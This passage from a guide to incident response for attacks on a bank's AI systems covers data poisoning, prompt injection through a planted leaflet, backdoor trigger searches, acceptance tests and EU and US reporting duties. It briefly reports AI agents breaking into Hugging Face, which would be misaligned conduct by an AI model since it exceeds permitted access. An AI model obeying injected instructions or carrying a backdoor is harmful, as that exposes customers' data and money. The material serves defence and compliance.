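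Gradient ascent ruined an image classifier but repaired summarisers, and *MUBox* (2025) also found that results vary considerably with the type of attack. Unlearning can work better than retraining when the defender has found only some of the poison. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, one method removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the poisoned examples. It weakens the weights most closely tied to those known examples. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) modified this method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

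The bank does not need unlearning for a classifier it can easily retrain, but the assistant's provider might be tempted to use unlearning. If the provider reports that it has repaired a poisoned model, the bank should ask which method it used and how it tested the result.

### Acceptance tests

CoSAI wants responders to try to reproduce the attack, and to check the model against performance and fairness thresholds before it fully returns to service. It leaves the details to each company. The bank could test a repaired fraud classifier like this:

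1. Reproduce the attack on the damaged version. Testers take 300 different fraudulent payments that v11 blocks, give each the rare category code, and run them through v15. If v15 blocks them too, the test has not reproduced the attack, and a pass by the new model would mean nothing.
2. Run the same payments through the repaired version.
3. Try variants, such as other rare codes, amounts and hours.
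4. Measure ordinary accuracy on recent payments, counting both the fraud that the model catches and the honest payments that it blocks.
5. Compare the results with the last clean version, payment by payment. Two versions can catch the same share of fraud and still disagree about hundreds of payments. If the disagreements are concentrated in a few shops, somebody should find out why.

Ordinary accuracy is worth measuring even though many backdoors do not affect it. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, planting the backdoor cut the number of test problems the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. Comparing it with the original model would have shown that something was wrong.

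Engineers can check some repairs without repeated trials. Once they have removed full mode from the payee checker, for example, they can read its code to confirm that it cannot return a full record. Repeated trials matter when the result depends on the language model, such as when the bank measures how often the assistant follows instructions in a hostile payment reference.

### What 300 clean trials can show

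Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If 300 hostile references all fail, the bank can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

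A 1% success rate may still be too high, because an attacker who made 10,000 attempts a day would succeed 100 times. To support a limit of one success a day, the bank would need about 30,000 trials without a successful attack.

The trials also have to be independent. The classifier always gives the same payment the same score, so replaying one payment 300 times counts as a single trial. Replaying one hostile reference 300 times against the assistant measures only how often that wording works.

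The bound fails completely if the testers don't know the trigger, because it applies only to inputs like the ones they tried. When Zhan and colleagues put their trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model misbehaved in none of 100 trials. The rule of three would put its rate below 3%, but the rate was 8% when the same trigger was put at random places. Inputs that resemble the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models behaved normally when they were given a phrase similar to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for the trigger in a model that responds to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The search produced close guesses, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor, though they could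 still have given a person a useful hint.

The bound also fails if an attacker adapts. Suppose one wording in a thousand works every time and the rest never do. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding none that work (0.999³⁰⁰), but an attacker can keep searching until one works and then use it on every customer. The bank should therefore run a fixed set of tests and also have people try to beat the repaired system, changing their approach after each failure.

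### Choosing between v11 and a new classifier

When the supplier reports the false codes on Tuesday 31 March, v15 is in service. Going back to v11 would discard four weekly rounds of learning about new kinds of fraud. The alternative is to train a new version, v16, on corrected data. Suppose the tests give these results:

| Version | Recent fraud caught | Fraud with the rare code caught | Ready |
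|---|---|---|---|
| v15 | 94% | 15% | In service |
| v11 | 88% | 88% | Within the hour |
| v16 | 94% | 94% | Friday 3 April |

The bank normally misses about 40 fraudulent payments a day. With v11, the old version, it would miss about 80, so using it for three days would let through roughly 120 extra fraudulent payments. That is acceptable because the switch closes a gap through which anyone who knew about the code could charge stolen cards.

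The bank could also keep v15 and have staff check every payment that carries the rare code. If the supplier restored the original codes, the rare code might apply to 0.1% of a million weekly payments. At three minutes each, checking them would take about 50 hours a week. This would preserve all the recent learning, but it would work only if the employee planted just one trigger. Rolling back to v11 also protects against undiscovered triggers planted since 3 March, so it is the safer choice while the investigation continues.

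Meanwhile, engineers prepare the data for v16:

- They restore the category that each shop had in the delivery of 2 March. The supplier has to provide categories for newer shops, and the bank checks these against another source.
- They compare that delivery with the latest one to look for changes missing from the supplier's list.
- They leave out payments at the affected shops since 8 March. The poisoned versions may have approved fraud that cardholders have not yet noticed, and the snapshot would count those payments as honest. The bank can add them back once customers have had time to complain.

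The training run must start from fresh weights. If it started from v15's, the bank would merely be fine-tuning a poisoned model.

### Staged release and closer monitoring

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with criteria to meet and approvals to obtain along the way. The bank could release v16 in four stages:

1. From 3 April, v16 scores every payment but v11 still makes the decisions. Staff study the payments on which the two disagree.
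2. From 6 April, v16 decides for 5% of cards, chosen at random.
3. From 13 April, it decides for half of them.
4. From 20 April, it decides for all of them, and v11 stays ready in case of trouble.

The bank pauses its Sunday retraining until the release is complete, since a new version would otherwise replace v16 halfway through. It also decides beforehand what would make it stop the release. In the week at 5%, v16 should miss about 14 fraudulent payments if it performs as well as it did in the tests, and about 28 if it is no better than v11. That difference is large enough to notice once cardholders' complaints have come in. But a small release cannot reveal a backdoor that nobody triggers, so the bank still needs the tests that use the rare code.

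Closer monitoring continues for perhaps eight weeks after the release, twice as long as the attack went unnoticed. Software compares each delivery of merchant data with the previous one and holds back any in which an unusual number of shops change category. The 300 payments with the rare code become a permanent test that every new classifier must pass.

The team also updates the threat model. CoSAI suggests holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident and giving each improvement an owner, but urgent changes should not wait for the review. After the incident with the false codes, the team ranks tampering by a supplier's employee higher because it has now happened. After the leaflet incident, the team adds a trust boundary on the nightly import to the assistant's diagram and a row for the insurer's website to its threat table. Before the bank turns the import back on, it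 requires a second employee to approve leaflets, as it already does for help pages.

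## Which notification laws an attack on a model can trigger

Hardly any notification laws mention adversarial machine learning. Most apply when an event has a particular effect, such as exposing personal data or interrupting a service, regardless of the attacker's technique. One attack may therefore require several reports, while another that took far more skill requires none.

Suppose the bank operates in several EU countries and belongs to an American group that is listed on a US stock exchange and also owns a bank in New York. Both banks use the same models.

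### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Article 33 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people concerned. A company that handles data on the controller's behalf, as the assistant's provider does for the bank, must alert the controller without undue delay.

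The planted leaflet clearly qualifies, because the assistant showed other people the balances and payments of 212 customers. Poisoning sometimes qualifies, because the definition includes alteration. If an employee falsely marks customers' payments as fraud, the bank's records about those customers are wrong. But the false category codes describe shops, and information about a company is not usually personal data.

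Membership inference is a harder case. Suppose that one payment in a hundred is in the bank's file of past disputes, and that an attacker's test flags 30% of the payments in the file and 1% of the others. The chance that a flagged payment really is in the file is

(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.23

The attack raised the attacker's chance of being right about a given customer from 1% to 23%. This is arguably a disclosure of personal data, because the GDPR covers information about an identifiable person even when it is uncertain or wrong. The counterargument is that there was no breach of security, because the attacker only submitted permitted queries and drew a conclusion. That argument is weaker if the attacker needed exact scores, which the bank hides from shoppers, and broke in to get them.

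The risk to the customer depends mostly on what membership in the training data reveals. For a general payments model, it shows little more than that someone has a bank card, but for a model trained only on the records of HIV patients, it reveals a diagnosis. Model inversion, which reconstructs training records or a person's attributes from a model's outputs, is more likely to count as a breach because the attacker obtains the data itself.

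A thief who copies a model's weights may also have taken personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took the view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from it is insignificant. A nearest-neighbour model fails that test because it contains its whole training set. For most other models, the bank would have to try extraction attacks on its own copy to find out whether they pass.

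Amendments proposed in November 2025 would narrow the duty to report. Under the package, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, companies would report only breaches likely to pose a high risk, within 96 hours and through a single EU reporting point. The leaflet would probably still have to be reported, but a 23% guess about one disputed payment probably would not. As of October 2026, Parliament and the member states had not begun negotiating the proposal, so the 72-hour rule still applies.

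Each US state has its own breach law, and most of these laws list the kinds of data they cover. At the end of 2025, many of the lists included a bank account number only in combination with a code or password that opens the account. A company might therefore not have to report a leak of names, balances and recent payments in those states, although it would in Europe. When a law covers a breach, the company usually has to tell the people affected, and often the state's attorney general. Some laws require this "without unreasonable delay", and others set a limit, such as New York's 30 days from discovery.

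The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, gives hospitals and health insurers up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify patients. If the breach affects 500 people or more, they must also notify the federal health department within the same limit. The law counts improper access to health records, or improper disclosure of them, as a breach. An attacker who recovered patients' records from a hospital's model would trigger the notification requirement, but one who poisoned the model so that it missed tumours would not, unless the attacker also saw records.

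### Disrupted services

Other laws apply when an incident interrupts or damages an important service. In Europe the main ones are NIS2, a cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, transport and health, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms. The NIS2 deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a guide to reporting AI incidents that also summarises related laws. The DORA and American entries are current to the end of 2025, and lawyers should check them for amendments.

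| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations, to a national response team or authority | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification |
| DORA | Financial firms, to their supervisor | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; then an update and a final report |
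| New York's financial cybersecurity rule | Firms with a state financial licence, to the Department of Financial Services | Determining that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours for an extortion payment |
| US federal banking rule | Banks, to their main federal regulator | Determining that a reportable incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| CIRCIA | Organisations in critical infrastructure, to CISA | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment |

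The deadlines in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) are not binding until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA had moved its target for that rule to May 2026, so the New York bank needs to check the rule's status before putting it in a playbook.

Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organisation's services. A power company would have to report an attack that poisoned its demand forecasts and caused blackouts, but not one that copied the forecasting model without affecting the supply.

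For banks, DORA's reporting rules replace those in NIS2. DORA classifies an incident as major based on criteria such as how many customers it affects, how long it lasts, whether data is lost and how much money the firm loses. A loss of more than €100,000 meets one threshold, but an incident normally has to meet more than one. A flood of questions that take a lot of computing power might qualify quickly if it took the assistant offline for a day. The false category codes would cause losses more slowly. If they let through 20 extra fraudulent payments a day at €200 each, the bank would take 25 days to lose €100,000. It could know about the poisoning for weeks before the incident became major, unless it estimated the final loss at the start.

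A card thief who shapes payments so that a fraud model scores them as low risk probably doesn't trigger DORA's notification duty. An incident under DORA must compromise the security of the firm's systems, but the thief has sent ordinary payment messages through the ordinary channel, and the bank would record the theft as card fraud.

New York's rule also applies when a firm must notify any other government body about a cybersecurity incident, even if the incident never threatened its services. If the New York bank's assistant leaked records covered by a state breach law, the bank would have to notify both the attorney general and its financial regulator.

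### Investors

A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed American companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it must not delay that decision unreasonably. The US attorney general can delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

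The definition covers unauthorised occurrences that jeopardise a company's systems or the information on them, including systems that other companies run for it. An incident can qualify without involving personal data or interrupting a service. Copying a hedge fund's trading model could trigger the duty to notify if the fund's parent company was listed and much of its value lay in the model. The leak of 212 customers' records, which requires a GDPR report within 72 hours, is probably too small to matter to investors in a large banking group.

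It is unclear whether poisoning through a well-behaved shop is "unauthorised", because each purchase was legitimate and the bank chose to train on it. The group's lawyers could reasonably argue that the scheme as a whole was unauthorised because its purpose was to corrupt the classifier. Losses large enough to interest investors would probably appear in the group's accounts anyway, but several months later.

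### Flaws in products

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software for the EU market to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report is due within a month for a severe incident, and within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability.

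The manufacturer files one report through a shared platform. It goes to the response team of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes the report to its counterparts in every other country where the product is on sale, though it can delay this in exceptional circumstances for security reasons.

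EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot that let an attacker steal company files by emailing an instruction. If researchers found a similar flaw today and nobody had exploited it, the manufacturer would not have to report it, however serious it was. If a criminal then used the flaw, the manufacturer would have to report it within 24 hours of learning of that use.

The deadline for the final report is hard to apply to prompt injection. For a conventional flaw, the 14 days run from the patch. No patch stops all prompt injection, so a manufacturer would have to treat a new filter or a restriction on a tool as the corrective measure, even if attackers could later get round it.

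The Act applies to products, so it usually doesn't cover a language model that customers reach only through the internet and that is not part of a product. The bank's own app may be a product, in which case the bank is its manufacturer. The bank should settle that question with its lawyers before an attack, because 24 hours is not enough time to do it.

### Serious incidents with high-risk AI

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. Providers must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. For a bank's own system, that authority is normally the financial supervisor.

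An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- somebody's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Once the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, it has to report the incident immediately if it can, and within 15 days in most cases. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a violation that harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first to meet a deadline.

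The draft guidance's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection can cause all of these, though the guidance does not discuss attackers. A fault in the system counts as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. A poisoned model can therefore count as a cause even though an attacker is also to blame.

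The reporting duty probably covers failures caused by attacks, although a provider could object that the guidance limits it to systems in their intended use or in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An attacker's use is not intended, but any attack in MITRE's or OWASP's catalogues is hard to call unforeseeable, and someone who corrupts training data may never use the system at all. The high-risk requirements also exist partly to deal with attacks, so it would be odd to exempt such failures from reporting. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that those requirements address.

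The limits on what counts as serious exclude far more attacks. The guidance limits the rights category to violations that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale; its example is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. Elsewhere it uses a single wrongly refused loan to illustrate indirect causation, but one refusal would not meet the scale requirement. The property category is written for physical objects. Damage must make the property unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price, which is hard to apply to money stolen from an account.

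The draft guidance limits what financial firms must report under Article 73 to rights violations, because DORA already requires them to report major incidents. It applies the same principle to critical infrastructure under NIS2, but two of its passages on this are hard to reconcile. One treats an irreversible disruption that a provider has reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too. A later one limits AI Act reports on infrastructure systems to rights violations. The Commission promised to explain later how these laws overlap.

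### Duties after an Article 73 incident

A deployer that finds a serious incident has to inform the provider immediately (within 24 hours, under the guidance), and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A bank that bought a credit model from a small company could therefore have to report and investigate the incident without access to the training data.

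The provider has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The guidance gives overwriting training data, changing log files and disabling monitoring tools as examples of such alterations. It also lists software updates and configuration changes to the parts involved, which responders use to contain attacks.

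The Act's wording restricts investigations but does not forbid emergency containment. A bank that switches from a poisoned model to an older one and keeps the poisoned files should be within the law. Rebuilding an index before copying it would be much riskier. The safest course is to send the authority a short message before any change the bank cannot undo.

The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under the draft, providers should answer the authority's questions within 24 hours, which gives the bank another reason to keep its lineage records in good order.

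The European Commission published this guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 24-hour limits and the examples are best treated as the Commission's provisional view. The 15-, 10- and 2-day limits are in the Act itself.

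### Does the AI Act's delay cover Article 73?

The regulation that amended the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes. It postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the technical requirements for those systems, and most of the duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

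Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the regulation does not amend or postpone it. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the provision's starting date, so on a literal reading the duty to report has applied for four months.

But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a credit-scoring system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, Article 73 arguably covers no Annex III systems. The amended Article 111 supports this interpretation. For high-risk systems on the market or in service before Chapter III's starting date, which include every credit model in use today, the Act applies to operators only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date on.

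Lawmakers may not have meant to delay Article 73, however, since they gave several other provisions new dates and could easily have done the same for it. They justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards, which a company does not need in order to report harm caused by its system. But they also cited the late establishment of national authorities, and a company does need somewhere to send its report.

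The stronger argument is that the provider's reporting duty is delayed, because a duty that depends on a classification can hardly apply before the classification does. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is clearly delayed, since it is in one of the postponed sections. The easiest way for a provider to deal with the remaining doubt is to report a clear and serious case voluntarily. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to start preparing now in any event, because systems due in 2027 and 2028 will need classification, documentation and agreements with suppliers.

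Under another amendment, if the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the provider reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which forwards the information to the national authority. The amendment makes an exception for certain systems that financial institutions provide, so reports about a bank's credit model should still go to the national supervisor.

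### The same false codes in two bank models

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people loans as a high-risk use. Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The 2026 regulation changed Annexes I and VIII and added a new annex, but it did not change Annex III, so the exemption remains.

Suppose the bank also has a credit model that uses the merchant feed to assess applicants' spending. The corrupt employee at the supplier assigns several hundred grocers the merchant code for betting shops. Most of the grocers' customers belong to one ethnic minority. The credit model starts rejecting those customers' loan applications because they seem to gamble, and the fraud classifier starts blocking their cards.

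The refused loans closely resemble the guidance's examples of a reportable rights violation. The blocked cards affect the same people for the same reason and may cause more immediate hardship, but Article 73 does not apply to the fraud classifier because it is not a high-risk system. The date each model entered service also matters.

| Model | Article 73 report for an attack in December 2026? | Article 73 report for an attack in January 2028? |
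|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier | No | No |
| Credit model in service since 2025, same design | Probably not | Probably not |
| Credit model in service since 2025, redesigned in December 2027 | Probably not | Yes, if the violation is large enough |
| Credit model first used in December 2027 | – | Yes, if the violation is large enough |

The exemption in the second row could last for years. According to the regulation's recitals, a system stays exempt as long as its design does not change. Weekly retraining with the same inputs and program probably does not change the design, even though it changes every weight in the model. Banks therefore have an incentive to leave an old credit model's design alone, even if that design is easier to poison.

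The bank may have to file other reports for both models. Under DORA, this depends on how far the false codes disrupted its services and how many customers they affected. If the loan refusals harmed people in several member states, the deadline under Article 73 could fall from 15 days to two.

### The largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The 2026 delay does not affect this duty.

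Article 55 sets no number of days, and the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, of which a model is one component. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, partly fills these gaps. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a frontier model's weights, and between two and 15 days to report the kinds of harm listed in Article 73. A bank usually has no deadline for reporting the theft of a fraud classifier.

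OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The first reports evidently did not tell regulators enough, since the Commission had to ask how many incidents there had been.

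California and New York have their own notification laws. California's, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

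None of these laws requires the bank to report anything, because it does not develop such models, or guarantees that it will be warned of an attack. If somebody poisoned the assistant's language model, the provider might report that to the AI Office within days but not tell the bank, unless their contract required it to.

### Attacks that need no report

The table applies the European and investor rules to five attacks on the bank. It assumes that the attacks happen in December 2026.

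| Attack | Reports probably due | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The planted leaflet exposes 212 customers' records | GDPR; DORA if the incident is major | Strangers saw personal data |
| False category codes let fraud through | DORA, once the damage is large enough | Corrupted data harms an important service |
| A hostile payment reference sends customers to a thief's phone number | Often none | The bank's records and services are intact |
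| A gang copies the fraud classifier by trying stolen cards | Usually none; SEC if material | No data leaks and no service stops |
| The app's filter removes a false phone number | None | Nobody suffers harm |

The hostile payment reference is the most troubling of these, given how much a customer could lose. But the assistant has not disclosed the customer's data to anyone else, and it is not a high-risk system. A few victims would not make the incident major under DORA. The bank might owe those customers compensation, and the customers might go to the police, but no notification law would prompt other banks to check their assistants for the same trick.

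The copied classifier matters because the gang can practise attacks on it. By the time the bank has something to report, the gang may already have used the same method on other banks.

The OECD calls an event that could have led to harm, such as a failed attack, an "AI hazard", and reserves "AI incident" for one that did. The law has no equivalent term for a hazard, and the AI Act does not require hazards to be reported. DORA lets financial firms notify their supervisor of significant cyber threats. This is voluntary under Article 19 of DORA, although the Commission's draft guidance describes it as an obligation.

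### The case for and against wider reporting

The best argument for wider reporting is that attacks often have more than one target. Suppose the supplier sells its merchant feed to 50 banks, and each has a 5% chance of noticing the false codes in any week. A single bank would take 20 weeks on average to notice them. If the banks notice independently, the chance that at least one does so in the first week is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A report from that bank could protect the other 49, but it would not have to report because it would have lost too little money by then.

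Reports would also help security teams rank threats, which they now have to do without reliable attack rates. The Commission's draft lists early detection of harmful patterns as the first purpose of Article 73, and authorities can only find those patterns in what companies send them.

However, authorities can receive too many reports. The Commission justifies its draft's focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that call for no action. The numbers support this filter for attempted attacks. If a hundred banks each reported the 10,000 false alarms that an assistant's detector can raise in a day, authorities would receive a million reports a day, almost all worthless.

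Reporting also takes time and money during an emergency. European lawmakers are trying to reduce that burden, and Rijo cites the Commission's estimate that its simplification package would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. A report of an unrepaired flaw is dangerous if it leaks, which is presumably why the Cyber Resilience Act lets response teams hold back some notifications. A company that has to report every weakness it finds may also search less thoroughly.

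These objections are strong against a duty to report every attempt, but much weaker against a duty to report confirmed tampering with data or models that several organisations share. Such cases are rare, and the recipients would know what to do with the report. Reports of failed attempts would be more useful as regular totals, provided companies also stated how many prompts or payments they had checked.

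A wider duty would still depend on companies' honesty and their ability to notice attacks. Uuk recounts that in November three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check AI providers' claims, since the most demanding obligations rest on what the providers say about themselves. Incident reports have the same weakness. A bank that does not log its prompts will seldom discover a successful injection, so it will seldom have one to report under any of these laws.

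## Meeting notification deadlines during a response

While engineers contain and repair the assistant, somebody else has to keep track of the reports the bank owes. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, advises companies to add AI incidents to their existing playbook, because a separate process would cause confusion and these incidents often overlap with cyber and privacy ones. The bank could add a register of deadlines, which a compliance officer opens as soon as the commander declares an incident:

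1. Record when the bank learned of the event, who learned of it and from what.
2. List every law and contract that might require a notice. If one does not apply, write down why.
3. Give each deadline a named owner and a deputy.
4. File what the bank knows by the deadline, and state what it does not know.
5. Keep a list of every figure sent to anyone, so that the bank can correct all the reports when a figure changes.

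The owners should all work from one fact sheet that gives times in a single time zone. Otherwise lawyers in Frankfurt and New York could report different times for the same phone call.

### Aware, classified and material

The deadlines start at different moments because each law ties its deadline to a different judgement. The GDPR deadline starts when the bank becomes aware of a breach, which the European Data Protection Board's guidelines define as being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. DORA's four hours start only when the bank classifies the incident as major, and the SEC's four business days start when the company determines that it is material.

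A company has some control over the last two moments, which is why the SEC forbids unreasonable delay and DORA has its 24-hour limit. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a bank that takes c hours to classify an incident must send its first notice within this many hours of becoming aware:

- c + 4 or 24, whichever is smaller, if c is 24 or less
- c + 4, if c is more than 24

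As a result, a bank that classifies an incident after 23 hours has one hour left to file, but one that takes 25 hours has four. Stalling would be risky, though, because the notice has to give the time of detection and the supervisor could ask about the delay.

The GDPR covers accidental disclosure, so its 72-hour notification deadline applies to a data leak even if the organisation does not yet know whether an attacker or a programming mistake caused it. A bank's first notice under DORA must state the incident's origin only if the bank knows it. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a reasonably likely link between the system and the harm is enough to require a report. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider that cannot tell within two days whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible should send an initial report.

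Whether a rise in missed fraud is reportable may depend on its cause. If changed shopping habits explain the rise, nobody compromised the bank's systems. Because a regulator may later argue that the notification period started earlier, the bank should record when the evidence of tampering became convincing, for example when an analyst saw several hundred shops change category on the same day.

### A timetable for the planted leaflet

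Suppose the customer who saw the plumber's balance had phoned at 08:54 on Monday 14 September 2026 instead of the Thursday. At 09:00 the responder confirms from the log that the answer contains another customer's data. Compliance staff classify the incident as major at 15:00.

The 212 exposed records are probably too few to matter to investors. But suppose that on Wednesday investigators find that the attacker took the records of another 300,000 customers by a second route, and the American parent company decides the same day that the incident is material.

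| Time | Event or deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 September, 09:00 | Bank becomes aware | GDPR's 72 hours and DORA's 24 hours start |
| Monday, 15:00 | Bank classifies the incident as major | DORA's four hours start |
| Monday, 19:00 | First DORA notice due | Four hours from classification end before 24 hours from awareness |
| Wednesday 16 September | Parent finds the incident material | SEC's four business days start |
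| Thursday 17 September, 09:00 | GDPR notice due | 72 hours from awareness |
| Thursday, 19:00 | Second DORA report due | 72 hours from the first notice, if the bank sent it at 19:00 |
| Tuesday 22 September | Form 8-K due | Thursday, Friday, Monday and Tuesday are the four business days |
| Monday 19 October, noon | Final DORA report due | One month from the second report ends on a Saturday |

The second DORA report is due even if nothing has changed, and sending the first notice early makes it due sooner. When normal service returns, the bank must send an updated report, and the final report is then due within a month of that update. If the bank cannot meet a deadline, it must tell the supervisor before the deadline passes and explain why.

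Banks get extra time at weekends for the final report only. If the bank had classified the incident at 15:00 on a Saturday, the first notice would have been due at 19:00 the same day. Somebody on the weekend rota therefore needs the authority and the login to file it.

The Tuesday deadline applies because the parent files as a domestic American company. Foreign private issuers, which include many European companies listed in the US, instead use Form 6-K for material incidents they disclose elsewhere (Lynn, 2023). A police request for secrecy would not extend the deadline by itself. According to SEC staff answers reproduced by PwC, the US attorney general has to notify the SEC in writing before the filing is due.

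The proposed 96-hour limit for GDPR notices would move that deadline to Friday at 09:00. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the reforms on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Two other duties belong in the register. The bank may have to tell the affected customers, and the GDPR sets no deadline in hours for doing so. If any of the 300,000 are customers of the group's New York bank, the American banking deadlines may apply too.

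### The facts each report needs

| Report | Technical facts | Where the bank finds them |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notice | How and when the bank detected the incident; why it is major; countries affected; origin, if known | Call record; chat log; tool log matched to customers' countries; import record for the leaflet |
| GDPR notice | Kinds of data; approximate numbers of people and records; likely consequences; measures taken | Tool log; raw outputs; commander's handover note |
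| DORA, second report | When the incident began; attacker's techniques; affected processes and systems; effect on customers; indicators of compromise | Earliest misuse in the tool log; retrieved passages; data-flow diagram; leaflet's address and hash |
| Form 8-K | Nature, scope and timing; material effects on the company, including likely ones | The same timeline; finance staff's estimates |
| DORA, final report | Root causes; when the bank removed them; costs and losses | Leaflet's lineage; version history of the payee checker; acceptance tests; accounts |

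Indicators of compromise are traces that help others recognise the same attack, such as a file's hash or a hostile web address.

The start date is easy to get wrong because the import record shows that the leaflet arrived on 8 September, but the tool log shows that someone had already misused the payee checker on 4 September. The final report also needs to give both root causes, which are that the checker still had its full mode and that nobody approved the insurer's leaflets before the store imported them.

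Form 8-K is the only public document in the table. The form's instructions, which Debevoise (2023) reproduces, allow a company to leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The parent can write that an attacker obtained account records through a customer-service tool without explaining how to ask for full mode, but the supervisor needs that explanation.

### When nobody knows how many people are affected

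If the tool log had not recorded which mode the payee checker used, staff would have to read all 1,900 chats that used the leaflet. At three minutes each, that would take about 95 hours. Before the first notice is due, they could read a random sample of 100. If three of those exposed a stranger's records, the best estimate for all 1,900 would be 57 chats, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 160.

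The bank could then report:

- the three chats it has confirmed;
- the estimate of 12 to 160, and how it made it;
- that the attacker could have reached any customer's account;
- when it will send a better figure.

The estimate counts chats, and one chat can expose several customers. It would also miss the attacker's three earlier chats, which did not use the leaflet. The bank should state both limits, because the true number may be much higher.

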